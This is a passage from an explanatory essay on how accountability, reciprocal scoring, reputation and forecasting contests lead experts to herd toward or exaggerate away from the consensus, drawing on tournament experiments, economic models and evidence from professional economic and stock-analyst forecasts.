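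Chang and colleagues also wanted to know whether forecasters helped other people. The raters were making their own forecasts, and after reading a justification they could change their number and credit the writer. For example, if a rater moved from 30 to 20 percent on an event that didn't happen, the writer would earn points for the improvement.

Process-accountable forecasters were the most persuasive. Raters updated after reading their comments 10.6 percent of the time, compared with 9.9 percent for the hybrid group and 8.2 percent for the outcome group. About 85 percent of all updates made the rater more accurate. The average improvement per update was the same whichever group wrote the comment, so the process group improved raters' accuracy more overall by persuading them more often.

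Across the three groups, the more often a group's explanations changed people's minds, the less accurate its forecasts were. Raters also found the process group's comments more useful. A supplementary analysis attributed most of that advantage to the comments being longer and applying more of the course's concepts. Among individual forecasters, though, the more accurate ones tended to write comments that raters found more useful. Still, if Marta's observatory began grading her explanations, the minister might find her more convincing without her forecasts improving.

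Hybrid accountability seems to be the best compromise, since it came close to outcome accountability on accuracy and close to process accountability on persuasion. Earlier research had given reasons to expect worse, because people who face two conflicting goals often concentrate on one and neglect the other, or put off deciding. Chang and colleagues tried only an equal weighting of process and outcome, so it is unknown whether another weighting would do better.

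### How far to trust the tournament

The largest difference in the table, between outcome accountability and none, has the weakest support. It comes from a separate platform, where the forecasters had heard about the tournament in the media and faced fewer entry requirements. Chang and colleagues write in one passage that they assigned these recruits at random to outcome accountability or to none, but in another that they did not assign people to the no-accountability group at random. If assignment was not random, the people in that group may have been weaker or less committed forecasters to begin with.

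Even with random assignment, the two groups would have differed in more than accountability, because the group with no accountability also got no training and no feedback on its forecasts. Chang and colleagues address the difference in training by noting that in the main tournament, outcome-accountable forecasters who skipped the training scored 0.269, no worse than those who took it. They have no similar check for feedback, so some of the 0.129 gap may come from people seeing their scores rather than from accountability.

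If the training course made no visible difference to the group averages that season, its techniques were a doubtful standard for judging process-accountable forecasters. Chang and colleagues reply that the training had improved accuracy in experiments in earlier seasons, and they concede that different guidelines might have worked better. They had one chance to design each system, so a critic can object that the less successful one had vague guidelines or slow feedback. The objection about feedback has some force, because process scores arrived once a month, while outcome scores arrived whenever a question closed.

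Outcome-accountable forecasters were also more likely to finish the season. Among those working alone, 86 percent did, compared with 78 percent of process-accountable forecasters. This difference could bias comparisons between the groups, because people who drop out may forecast differently from those who remain.

The main comparison still has value, because Chang and colleagues assigned forecasters to the three accountable groups at random, the groups were large, and the questions were real. It supports the fairly narrow conclusion that scoring forecasters' accuracy works at least as well as grading their method when they face many questions and soon learn the answers. Those conditions differ enough from a single laboratory session to explain much of the disagreement with Siegel-Jacobs and Yates.

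### When the answer never comes

Forecasters can be held accountable for outcomes only when the outcomes are known. In the tournament, about three questions closed each month for each outcome-accountable forecaster, whereas catastrophe probabilities won't be scored in time. Telling AI researchers that future generations will check their numbers wouldn't recreate the tournament's conditions, especially if the benefit came from repeated correction. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accept that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to such questions, because feedback is slow and good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

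An organiser could fall back on process accountability and grade the explanations. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose also scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgments. They focus on reciprocal scoring, a method that Karger, Monrad and colleagues set out in a 2021 preprint, *Reciprocal Scoring*. The organisers recruit people with good forecasting records, divide them into separate groups, and ask each person to predict the median forecast of the other group. Whoever comes closest earns the most, and no one has to wait for the outcome.

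Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a blog post on the proposal, explains how guessing other people's guesses could produce honest forecasts. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

Karger and colleagues make this precise with a model in which each forecaster cares about two things, being close to the truth (with weight α) and being close to the other forecasters' average (with weight π, which the organisers set through the prize). Her best forecast is then a weighted average:

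(α × her estimate of the truth + π × the average she expects from the others) ÷ (α + π)

In the model, each forecaster has only one piece of evidence, which is private and unbiased. It gives her the same best guess about the truth and about what the others will say, so she reports what she believes. A bigger prize gives her a reason to work harder on her forecast without distorting it.

Marta also knows that most of her colleagues say 10 percent. Suppose she believes the probability is 30 percent, expects the other group's median to be 10 percent, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. Her best forecast is (30 + 3 × 10) ÷ 4, or 15 percent, the same number she gave the newspaper. If she cared only about the prize, she would write 10 percent.

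### Four ways to go wrong

Karger and colleagues recognise this problem and three others. For Marta's case, they propose recruiting only people with strong records, because a forecaster who respects the other group has no reason to expect it to be biased. This works better for forecasting next year's oil price than for forecasting the eruption of a volcano that has not erupted in living memory, or any other event on which forecasters have no record of success.

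A forecaster may also have evidence that the other team lacks, such as an article in a language few people read. If she thought nobody on that team had seen it, she would do best to ignore it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5 percent. For a team of six, the chance is 53 percent, and there may be only six experts on Marta's volcano.

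Laziness is harder to prevent. If three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and win a prize only if they agree, they could all write zero without thinking, all write 100 million after a quick search, or all write 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues show that the lazy answers stop being stable if everyone knows that at least one person will always do the work and expects careful work to lead to the same number. The second assumption is hard to meet on questions where careful people reach very different answers.

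Finally, friends on different teams could agree on their numbers in advance. To prevent this, Karger and colleagues suggest hiding who is on which team. This is one of the few cases in which anonymity from peers protects the scoring.

### What the experiments on reciprocal scoring found

In the first of two studies, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, including Covid cases, the weather and oil prices. One group could win bonuses for coming closest to the real figures, and a second for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In the third group, bonuses went to people chosen at random.

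Karger and colleagues expressed each person's error in standard deviations relative to the average error of the group with no accuracy incentive, so lower is better. The median was −0.53 for people scored against reality, −0.52 for people scored against the panel, and −0.34 for people with no accuracy incentive. Both scored groups also spent longer on the survey than the unscored group. When the researchers counted the whole range of outcomes people considered likely, instead of only their central estimate, the group scored against reality did slightly better than the group scored against the panel (−0.61 compared with −0.51).

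The experiment supports a narrower claim than the full proposal. The superforecasters could win prizes for being right about the real figures, so they weren't guessing what anybody else would say. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, therefore places the experiment closer to proxy scoring, which scores people against a stand-in that is known to be good. Two groups that only predict each other have no such stand-in. The review describes reciprocal scoring proper as a group version of "output agreement", in which people are rewarded for matching answers.

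In the second study, two teams of about a dozen successful forecasters did predict each other's estimates. In the summer of 2020 they estimated US Covid deaths with and without each of 13 policies, such as closing schools or requiring masks. The teams had no contact with each other, but their rankings of how many lives each policy would save in 2020 matched closely, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would be identical rankings). Later research agreed with some of the rankings, including the low places for contact tracing and bans on large gatherings, but gave weaker support to the three-week stay-at-home order, which the forecasters had rated the best single policy.

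Karger and colleagues take the match between the teams as evidence that the method gives stable forecasts, but stable forecasts can still be wrong. The forecasters' median for total US deaths was 280,000 in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The country reported just under 379,000 deaths in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had reported their true beliefs. Of the 19 who answered, 12 said they always had and 7 said they had sometimes reported something else, with an average difference of about 15 percent. Karger and colleagues call that minimal, and for ranking policies it may be. But more than a third of these respondents sometimes misreported their beliefs, even though they had excellent records and no obvious reputation at stake.

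Experts on AI would have more reason to shade their forecasts toward their colleagues' views, because many already know roughly what those colleagues say about catastrophe. Two panels that had read the same surveys could predict each other's median accurately without examining the evidence closely, and they would be paid under reciprocal scoring as if they had examined it. A researcher with good grounds for an unusual number would lose money by stating it.

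## When does reputation reward agreeing with colleagues, and when does it reward standing out?

Reciprocal scoring openly rewards forecasters for matching one another. An ordinary career can do the same without anyone intending it, and it can also reward standing out. Since about 1990, economists have modelled both effects, mostly for investment managers, stock analysts and economic forecasters. The models assume that forecasters work out what is best for their careers and do it, so they describe what the incentives favour. Only data can show whether experts respond to those incentives.

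### Being wrong in company

John Maynard Keynes wrote that it is better for one's reputation "to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". The blog post *Bill Belichick and John Maynard Keynes* (2009) adds that failing unconventionally is worst. Its example is an American football coach who was six points ahead with about two minutes left and took a gamble that most coaches would have avoided. The gamble failed, his team lost, and the economist Steve Levitt expected the decision to become one of the most criticised in the sport.

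Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, model this idea with two managers who decide, one after the other, whether to make the same kind of investment. Each has private evidence, which is either favorable or unfavorable. A smart manager's evidence helps predict how the investment will do, while a dumb manager's evidence is noise, and nobody, including the managers, knows who is smart. Employers later see the outcome and revise their opinion of both managers.

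Scharfstein and Stein assume that smart managers tend to make the same mistakes, because they all see real evidence, which is sometimes misleading. If both managers invest and lose money, employers can attribute the losses to bad luck that would have affected any competent manager. A manager who loses money alone has no such excuse. So if the first manager invests, the second will too, even when her own evidence is unfavorable.

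In a comment on the model, also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) show that managers can herd even without this tendency to share mistakes. Suppose everyone starts out thinking the investment has a 55 percent chance of paying off, and each manager's evidence is right 60 percent of the time. The first manager has good evidence and invests, which raises the chance to about 65 percent. The second has bad evidence, which lowers it back to 55 percent. She still thinks success is more likely than failure, so she expects her own evidence to turn out wrong. To look smart, she invests as if her evidence were good, and nobody learns that it was bad. If a failure would cost 1.5 times as much as a success would earn, her investors would have preferred her not to invest.

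Rare events make this worse. With the same quality of evidence, even the first manager's choice reveals nothing about what she has seen when the starting probability is below 40 percent or above 60, because the outcome that was more likely at the start stays more likely whatever her evidence. If someone asked Marta for a yes or no about a volcano with a 10 percent chance of erupting, she would say no with or without alarming gas readings. If they asked for a probability, she could at least raise it in response to the readings.

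*Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior* (Trueman, 1994) models stock analysts who publish numerical earnings forecasts and whose clients pay them for perceived ability. In the model, analysts keep their forecasts closer to the earnings people already expect than their information justifies. The weaker analysts also imitate forecasts that others have already announced.

Learning from colleagues can also hide information, though it is not herding in the sense used here. If nine volcanologists with independent evidence had already said that the volcano would stay quiet, Marta might honestly say the same, and readers would learn nothing from her forecast about her own readings. Ottaviani and Sørensen call this statistical herding.

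### Shading a forecast with nobody to copy

In a later paper, *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006), the same two economists show that concern for reputation can pull a forecaster towards the consensus, which here means what everybody already expects, even without colleagues to imitate. Their model needs only one forecaster, some information that everybody shares, and an audience that will eventually see the outcome.

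Suppose the consensus is 5 percent and Marta honestly forecasts 19 percent. Readers who trust her know that her forecast combines the consensus with her own evidence, so they might infer that her evidence alone pointed to 50 percent. Once the outcome is known, they will judge her by how close that evidence came to the truth.

Marta doesn't expect the truth to be near 50, though. Her best guess is 19, and she would look better informed if readers thought her evidence had pointed to 19. To give that impression, she has to state about 10, which is what an honest forecaster with evidence of 19 would state. This differs from simple copying because her aim is to hide the noise in her own evidence, not to resemble anybody.

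Shading her forecast towards the consensus helps a forecaster's reputation only while readers take the forecast at face value. Once they expect shading, they will correct for it, which gives her a reason to shade further, so she can't credibly give a precise forecast. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that she can still convey coarse information. In their simplest case, she can credibly say whether her evidence points above or below the consensus, but not how far. Her forecasts are then no longer biased towards the consensus, but they carry less information than honest ones.

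Readers could prevent all this by committing in advance to judge her only by how far her forecast was from the outcome. In the model, she then does best by forecasting honestly. But real employers and clients use everything they know to work out how good she is.

### Prizes for being right alone

Forecasters have a reason to exaggerate when being right brings a greater reward if few others were right. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models economic forecasters who all have the same information and beliefs. Some clients follow their accuracy closely, while occasional clients go to whoever did best last time. In equilibrium, where no forecaster gains by changing only their own forecast, they publish a range of numbers that mimics the true probability distribution.

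An example with invented numbers shows how competing for a prize can lead experts with the same beliefs to make different predictions. A hundred volcanologists all believe that a volcano has a 60 percent chance of staying quiet, a 30 percent chance of a small eruption and a 10 percent chance of a large one. Those who predict the right outcome share a prize equally. If all of them predict quiet, each can expect 0.6 percent of the prize on average. One who switched to a large eruption would have a 10 percent chance of winning all of it, so people will switch until 60 predict quiet, 30 a small eruption and 10 a large one. Each then expects 1 percent of the prize, and nobody gains by switching again. A newspaper would report that the experts were deeply divided, though their beliefs had not changed.

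Another version of the paper, *Rational bias in macroeconomic forecasts*, lets incentives differ between forecasters. Those whose pay depends most on publicity rather than accuracy deviate furthest from the consensus.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) add private evidence to this kind of contest. A large number of forecasters each state a number, and whoever comes closest to the truth wins. Suppose everyone else is honest, and Marta considers moving her forecast slightly away from the consensus. Her honest estimate is the number most likely to be right, so a small step away barely lowers her chance of being right. But the number of rival forecasts falls steadily with distance from the consensus, so if she wins, she will share the prize with fewer people. A small step away therefore raises her expected winnings. The others reason in the same way, and they all spread out until a further step would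 no longer raise their expected winnings.

### The same arguments in formulas

Let *c* be the consensus and *s* what Marta's private evidence suggests on its own. Their precisions are *v* for the consensus and *t* for the evidence, where precision is one divided by the variance, so a higher number means less uncertainty. Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Marta's honest estimate is then an average weighted by precision:

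*E* = (*t* × *s* + *v* × *c*) ÷ (*t* + *v*)

Her evidence gets a weight of *t*/(*v* + *t*) and the consensus gets the rest, so each gets half if they are equally precise.

The simplest way to represent a fear of being conspicuous is to add a penalty for distance from the consensus. Suppose Marta chooses her report *r* to make (*r* − *E*)² + *k*(*r* − *c*)² as small as possible, where *k* is the strength of the penalty relative to her wish to be accurate. The answer is

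*r* = (*E* + *kc*) ÷ (1 + *k*)

With *k* = 0 she reports her honest estimate, and with *k* = 1 she reports the midpoint between that estimate and the consensus. The model of reciprocal scoring had the same form, but with a prize for matching the other group instead of a penalty.

Ottaviani and Sørensen consider a forecaster who shades her forecast to look well informed and whose readers believe her. They derive that she gives her private evidence a weight of (*t*/(*t* + *v*))², the square of the honest weight. Her forecast is the same as the penalised report with *k* = *v*/*t*, so the weaker her evidence is relative to the consensus, the more she behaves like someone facing a heavy penalty.

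The contest takes more work. Suppose every rival puts a weight *C* on private evidence and 1 − *C* on the consensus. Marta wants a report *r* that is likely to be right and that few rivals share. She balances the two where

(*t* + *v*)(*r* − *E*) = *t*(1 − *C*)²/*C*² × (*r* − *c*)

The left side is the cost of moving further from her honest estimate, and the right side is the gain from a thinner crowd. In equilibrium she uses the same weight as everyone else, so *r* = *Cs* + (1 − *C*)*c*. Putting that into the equation and simplifying gives

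*vC*² + *tC* − *t* = 0

The positive solution always lies between the honest weight and 1. When the precisions are equal, it is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

Suppose the consensus on Marta's volcano is 5 percent, her private evidence alone suggests 50 percent, and the two are equally precise. In log-odds, these probabilities are −2.94 and 0.

| What Marta is trying to do | Weight on her own evidence | Log-odds of her report | Report |
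|---|---|---|---|
| State what she believes | 0.5 | −1.47 | about 19% |
| Win a contest with many entrants | 0.618 | −1.12 | about 25% |
| Avoid standing out (*k* = 1) | 0.25 | −2.21 | about 10% |

The same expert could state both 10% and 25% from the same evidence, though a reader might suppose that two experts had studied different volcanoes.

The example is simplified. It averages the consensus and the evidence because it treats them as two noisy measurements of one underlying risk. Judges could score a real contest only on whether the volcano erupted. They would never learn that the correct probability was 22 percent, so they could not tell whose number came closest. The 25 percent therefore shows the direction of the distortion but only roughly its size.

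Most experts probably feel both pressures. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines them in one model, where θ is the strength of the concern for reputation relative to the contest. If both precisions are set to 1, the weight on private evidence is (√(5 − 4θ) − 1)/2. When θ is zero, Marta reports 25 percent, as she would in the contest alone. At 0.25 the pressures cancel exactly and she reports her honest estimate of 19 percent. At about 0.69 she reports 10 percent, and as θ approaches 1 her report falls to the consensus of 5 percent and no longer reflects her evidence. Her report is honest only when θ is 0.25, and the model includes nothing that would move her towards that value.

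Readers who knew Marta's incentives could convert either the 10 or the 25 back to 19, but they would need to know *k* or θ, and hardly anyone does. Coarse forecasts are worse because even a reader who fully understands the incentives cannot recover detail that the forecaster left out.

### What a name on the forecast should do

The models disagree about which way attaching a name moves a forecast. Removing Marta's name should raise her report from about 10 percent to about 19 percent if she mainly fears standing out, but lower it from about 25 percent to about 19 percent if she mainly wants publicity. If a study finds no average difference between named and anonymous forecasts, the participants may not care who sees their answers, or attaching names may move some people's forecasts up and others' down. Comparing the spread of the named and anonymous forecasts could help distinguish these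 cases.

Anonymity from the public is enough to remove the reputational reward for being the only panellist who was right. But if the penalty for standing out comes from fellow panellists, only anonymity from them removes it.

Where readers already expect forecasters to shade their forecasts, attaching names should make the forecasts vaguer without raising or lowering them on average. Anonymous forecasts would then be more finely graded, but comparing averages would not reveal this difference.

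Anonymity may not restore honesty. Marinovic and colleagues point out that their theory makes no prediction for an anonymous survey, because when nobody can reward or blame Marta for her answer, no answer benefits her more than another. She may tell the truth because she loses nothing by doing so. She may also repeat the number she has already published, to save herself trouble or because the organisers, who still know who she is, might notice a discrepancy. Anonymity removes a reason to misreport, but to predict that people will then report honestly, we must also assume that they prefer honesty when they lose nothing by it.

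### Junior and senior forecasters

Junior forecasters have more reputation still to earn, so we would expect a larger *k* for them. Ottaviani and Sørensen reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. Their shading result assumes that forecasters don't know how good they are. Those who do know have a reason to exaggerate their disagreement with the consensus. Skilled forecasters rely more on their own evidence and so tend to land further from the consensus, which makes distance from it look like a sign of skill. Juniors have had little chance to learn their own ability, so they should be more cautious than seniors who are confident in theirs.

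Marinovic and colleagues find that people exaggerate their differences from the consensus in fields where the shared information is precise, and are cautious where the subject is so uncertain that standing apart impresses nobody. Prendergast and Stole predict that people who must repeatedly act in public on the same question will be bold as juniors and cautious as seniors, rather than the reverse.

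The contest model predicts boldness in whoever gains most from publicity, who could as easily be a newcomer without clients as a veteran with a newspaper column. It makes no separate prediction about age.

### Events that never resolve

An AI researcher who gives a catastrophe probability knows that no audience will be able to check it. Marinovic and colleagues conclude that a forecaster who cares only about reputation, and whose outcome nobody ever observes, would repeat what everybody already believes, because any departure might be noise and no later event can prove her right. In that situation, Marta would say 5 percent regardless of her gas readings.

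The penalised report also falls when the score disappears. The penalty *k* is measured relative to her wish to be accurate, which may come partly from expecting a score. If removing the score raises *k* from 1 to 3, her report falls from about 10 percent to about 7. Without a score, only a personal commitment to stating what she believes keeps her report above the consensus.

A forecasting contest has no winner if the event never resolves, but the incentive to show off skill remains and may even grow. In Prendergast and Stole's model, the audience judges a manager on the action alone, without seeing the outcome, and managers exaggerate their information when they know how good it is. So unsure experts have a reason to stay near the consensus, while confident experts have a reason to move far from it. If both effects operate, a field asked about an unresolvable event could produce a cluster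 of conventional answers and a scatter of dramatic ones, with too few in between, even if the experts' private beliefs varied smoothly.

This combination is an inference from separate models, and nobody has derived it from a single one. But it suggests that the shape of the distribution deserves as much attention as the average in interpreting such surveys.

### Why agreement doesn't prove herding

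Honest experts who share information agree, so a tight cluster of forecasts does not by itself show that experts are protecting one another. If six volcanologists start from the same records, see the same satellite images and have no private evidence, honest reporting would give six identical forecasts.

Forecasters can also agree closely whether they know a lot or a little. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the variance of honest forecasts around their average is *t*/(*t* + *v*)², where *t* is the precision of private evidence and *v* is the precision of the consensus. The variance is small when private evidence is very poor, because everyone stays near the consensus, and when private evidence is excellent, because everyone lands near the truth. With *v* set to 1, forecasters whose evidence is as precise as the consensus have a variance of 0.25 if they are honest and about 0.06 if they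 shade their forecasts to look well informed. Honest forecasters also have a variance of about 0.06 if their evidence is fourteen times as precise as the consensus, or one fourteenth as precise, so someone who sees only how closely the forecasts cluster can't tell these three groups apart.

Shared mistakes are no better evidence that experts copied one another than agreement is. If magma starts to rise a week after six experts have each published a low probability of an eruption, all six will be wrong in the same direction even if none of them copied another.

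An overly cautious panel average doesn't show that members are misreporting, because honest forecasts can produce one too. Marinovic and colleagues show that the average of honest forecasts sits too close to the shared starting point, because every member's forecast counts the shared information again. Suppose ten volcanologists have independent evidence, each as precise as the 5 percent consensus, and their evidence averages 50 percent. Their honest reports will average about 19 percent on the log-odds scale. Pooling the ten pieces of evidence directly would count the consensus only once, with a weight of one eleventh, and give about 43 percent, more than twice the panel's average.

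A better test uses outcomes to look for predictable errors. Shaded forecasts have them, but honest ones don't, because an honest forecaster would already have corrected any error she could predict. If Marta made many forecasts like the one in the example, the events she gave 10 percent would happen about 19 percent of the time. If she were exaggerating, the events she gave 25 percent would also happen about 19 percent of the time. Researchers can therefore use outcomes to check whether forecasts that differ from the consensus tend to be too close to it or too far from it. However, the coarse forecasts in Ottaviani and Sørensen's reputational model pass this test even though they withhold information. The test also requires a good measure of what everyone knew when the forecasts were made.

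## Do professional forecasters shade the numbers published under their names?

In models of reputation and contests, forecasters may either herd or exaggerate, so we need data to find out which they do. The best records come from economic forecasting, where journalists, newsletters and central banks have collected forecasts of growth, inflation and interest rates for decades. Only some of them publish the forecasters' names, and the outcomes are known within a year or two.

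### A survey that hides names and panels that print them

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects forecasts every three months from a few dozen economists, mostly at banks, Wall Street firms, consultancies and large companies. Two other organizations started the survey in 1968, and the Philadelphia Fed took it over in 1990, after participation had dropped from more than 50 people to fewer than 20. Most questions require a single figure, such as next year's inflation, but a few require probabilities, such as the chance that output will fall in a given quarter.

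The Philadelphia Fed publishes each person's forecasts under a code number, so researchers can follow one forecaster for years without knowing who it is. It also lists recent contributors by name, but its *Frequently Asked Questions* rule out linking a name to a projection. Participants are therefore anonymous to the public and to one another, but not to the bank.

In *Introducing*, an article about the survey from inside the bank, Croushore (1993) explains why responses are anonymous. An economist can state what she expects of interest rates even if it contradicts her firm's official position, and she can take an extreme view without pressure to conform. The drawback is that she can't claim credit for a good forecast and nobody can hold her accountable for a bad one. Croushore reports that some economists expect accuracy to suffer as a result.

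Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a monthly newsletter founded in 1976, prints the forecasters' names, as do the *Business Week* and *Wall Street Journal* surveys. Laster and colleagues describe an annual Blue Chip dinner honouring the previous year's most accurate forecaster, and a *Business Week* profile of the winner with a photograph. Journalists have little reason to draw attention to the worst forecaster, because firms might then stop taking part. A bold forecast in one of these surveys may therefore bring the forecaster a lot of publicity if it is right and do little harm if it is wrong.

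### Whose forecasts stray furthest

Laster and colleagues tested their model on 1,197 Blue Chip forecasts of the next year's economic growth from 129 firms over twenty years. They reasoned that industrial companies want accurate forecasts for their own planning, independent consultants need to be noticed, and banks and securities firms fall in between. The table shows each group's average distance from the consensus, in percentage points of growth.

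| Employer | Average distance from the consensus |
|---|---|
| Independent forecasters | 0.82 |
| Securities firms | 0.52 |
| Others, such as insurers and government agencies | 0.45 |
| Econometric modelling firms | 0.43 |
| Banks | 0.41 |
| Industrial corporations | 0.37 |

The order is close to what they predicted, although the type of employer explains only 10 percent of the variation between forecasts. Almost no group was consistently more optimistic or pessimistic than the others.

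Distance from the consensus doesn't prove exaggeration, because a forecaster with excellent private evidence ought to stand apart. If such evidence explained the independents' distance, they should have been unusually accurate, but they made the largest errors. Over the whole period, the consensus was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long records, and its typical error was 22 percent smaller than the average firm's. A forecaster who cared only about accuracy would have done well to stay close to it.

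The independents may have been worse forecasters, or more convinced of their own opinions, and those traits may have led them to set up on their own. *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004) also found differences by type of employer in the *Wall Street Journal* panel, but they were no longer statistically significant when the analysis allowed each forecaster a personal tendency to stray. Few people in the panel changed employers, so the data can't separate the effect of the job from the effect of the person who chose it.

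### Do forecasters become bolder with experience?

The economist Owen Lamont tested whether forecasters moved away from the consensus as they gained experience. He used the *Business Week* survey for 1971 to 1992, which covered 118 economists and printed their names, and measured how far each forecast was from the average of everybody else's. That distance grew with the forecaster's years in the survey. The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996) reports that forecasts of economic growth moved a further 0.22 percentage points from the consensus for every ten years of experience, when growth itself was often only 2 or 3 percent.

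Lamont, in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, also found that accuracy declined as forecasters became older and more established, and he concluded that reputation played a role. Much of the change came from 11 people who founded firms named after themselves during the period, while people who stayed with one employer changed little. Mitchell and Pearce point out that the decline in accuracy also disappears once Lamont accounts for the self-employed. So the finding mostly concerns forecasters who come to depend on publicity and has only a loose connection to age.

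Tom Stark, an economist at the Philadelphia Fed, repeated Lamont's test on the anonymous survey. His *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) contradicts Lamont's results. Stark suggests that a difference in how the two surveys are run can explain both sets of results. Anonymity is the obvious candidate, because veterans have no reason to make bold forecasts in a survey that can't bring them publicity.

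Lamont's age effect vanishes when names aren't published, but it doesn't appear in every named panel either. Mitchell and Pearce repeated the test on the *Wall Street Journal*'s named forecasts of interest rates and the dollar-yen exchange rate from 1982 to 2002, and found the opposite effect. Someone with ten years in the survey was about 0.04 percentage points closer to the average interest-rate forecast than a newcomer. The difference is tiny, and Mitchell and Pearce note that some of it may come from bold, inaccurate forecasters dropping out to avoid embarrassment.

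The results confirmed that forecasters who own their firms stray further from the average forecast. Those whose firms bore their names deviated more than others by 0.13 to 0.22 percentage points for interest rates and about 1.7 yen for the exchange rate.

Pons-Novell (2003) studied unemployment forecasts from the Livingston survey, which keeps forecasters' names secret. He found differences by type of employer but no increase in boldness with age. Neither effect therefore depends consistently on anonymity, since boldness grew with experience in one survey that published names but not in another, and type of employer made a difference even when names were secret.

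Tests of the effect of experience in the Survey of Professional Forecasters also have a data problem. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Caveats on Using the Individual Identification Numbers*, the same number could stand for different people before the bank took over the survey. A forecaster who appears to have fifteen years of experience in the early records may be two people who took part at different times, with a gap between them, which would tend to hide any real effect of experience.

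### Stock analysts and a test for herding

Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings under their own names, and employers can promote or dismiss them partly on the results. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs for bold forecasts, even among equally accurate analysts. Accordingly, inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus.

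The penalty for a bold forecast depends on its direction. In later work, Hong and Kubik found that among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to move to a prestigious firm. Accuracy mattered less, and optimism more, when analysts covered shares their own firm had helped to sell. An analyst at such a firm who privately expects bad news therefore has reason to soften it, whatever her colleagues forecast.

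If inexperienced analysts have little private evidence to add, staying close to the consensus is not herding. *Who Herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) introduced a test that accounts for this possibility by comparing forecasts with actual earnings.

Suppose the consensus is that a company will earn $1.00 a share, but an analyst concludes from her evidence that earnings are equally likely to be above or below $1.10. If she publishes $1.10, she will overshoot half the time. If she herds and publishes $1.05, earnings will usually come in above her forecast, and if she exaggerates and publishes $1.15, they will usually come in below it.

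Bernhardt and colleagues measured the share of forecasts above the consensus that turned out too high and the share below it that turned out too low, then averaged the two. An average of one half is consistent with honesty, a lower one indicates herding, and a higher one indicates exaggeration.

Averaging the two shares limits the effect of errors that all the analysts have in common. If an unexpected recession makes every forecast too high, the first share rises and the second falls, so the average stays roughly where it was. Analysts who agree because they have read the same reports don't bias the result either, because the test doesn't measure how closely the forecasts cluster.

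The average was above one half, which means analysts exaggerated by overshooting the consensus in the direction of their own information. This is consistent with the evidence on dismissals, because analysts as a whole can exaggerate even if young analysts do so less than older ones.

### Ambition or overconfidence

Forecasters can exaggerate their published forecasts without meaning to. A forecaster who sincerely overrates her own evidence will make the same errors as one who wants to stand out. Anonymity can remove the reward for standing out, but it can't correct overconfidence.

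Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996), who studied forecasts of the interest rate on US Treasury bills, favoured the psychological explanation. According to Laster and colleagues' summary, a forecaster's error grew by 5.6 to 7.9 basis points for every 10 basis points (0.10 percentage points) by which she raised her forecast relative to the previous month's consensus. Only about 2 to 4 basis points of each 10-point increase were justified. The forecasters who strayed most also had the largest errors.

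Ehrbeck and Waldmann argued that nobody trying to look competent would behave this way, because straying made forecasters less accurate and made them resemble the least accurate people in the profession. They concluded that forecasters were overconfident. Laster and colleagues answer that clients remember who was spectacularly right and don't study forecasters' habits, so straying makes sense as long as the occasional success brings in enough business.

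Incentives explain the evidence from analysts somewhat more easily than general overconfidence does. Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts’ Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found that analysts on average gave their private information too much weight, especially when their forecasts were more favorable than the consensus. When their forecasts were less favorable, they overweighted it less and sometimes gave it too little weight. General overconfidence should lead analysts to overweight good and bad news alike, whereas Hong and Kubik describe careers that reward good news.

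Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, looked for strategic behavior in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, where anonymity ought to have removed it. They tested for predictable errors. Earlier researchers had already found one in the survey, which was that forecasters who raised their forecasts tended to raise them too far.

Gemmi and Valchev separated shared news from private news. Participants learn the average of the previous round before answering the next one, so it is news they all share. Gemmi and Valchev measured how far this average differed from what could have been expected and added that difference to the analysis. Participants adjusted their forecasts too little in response to the shared news and too much in response to the rest of their information, as the contest model predicts.

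Gemmi and Valchev also ran the test on the Greenbook, the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare for their own policymakers. The Greenbook covers the same variables, but the Fed releases it only after five years, so the staff have no clients to impress. They found no sign of overreaction or underreaction in the Greenbook forecasts.

If the model is right, the spread of forecasters' true beliefs is an estimated 20 to 80 percent smaller than the spread of the forecasts they publish in the survey.

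Gemmi and Valchev's working paper had not been peer reviewed. Incentives could explain why forecasters neglect shared news, but so could overconfidence about private evidence. Gemmi and Valchev reject a different psychological theory, that people overreact to all news. The Greenbook comparison supports the incentive explanation, but a large professional staff preparing one forecast together may be less overconfident than an individual.

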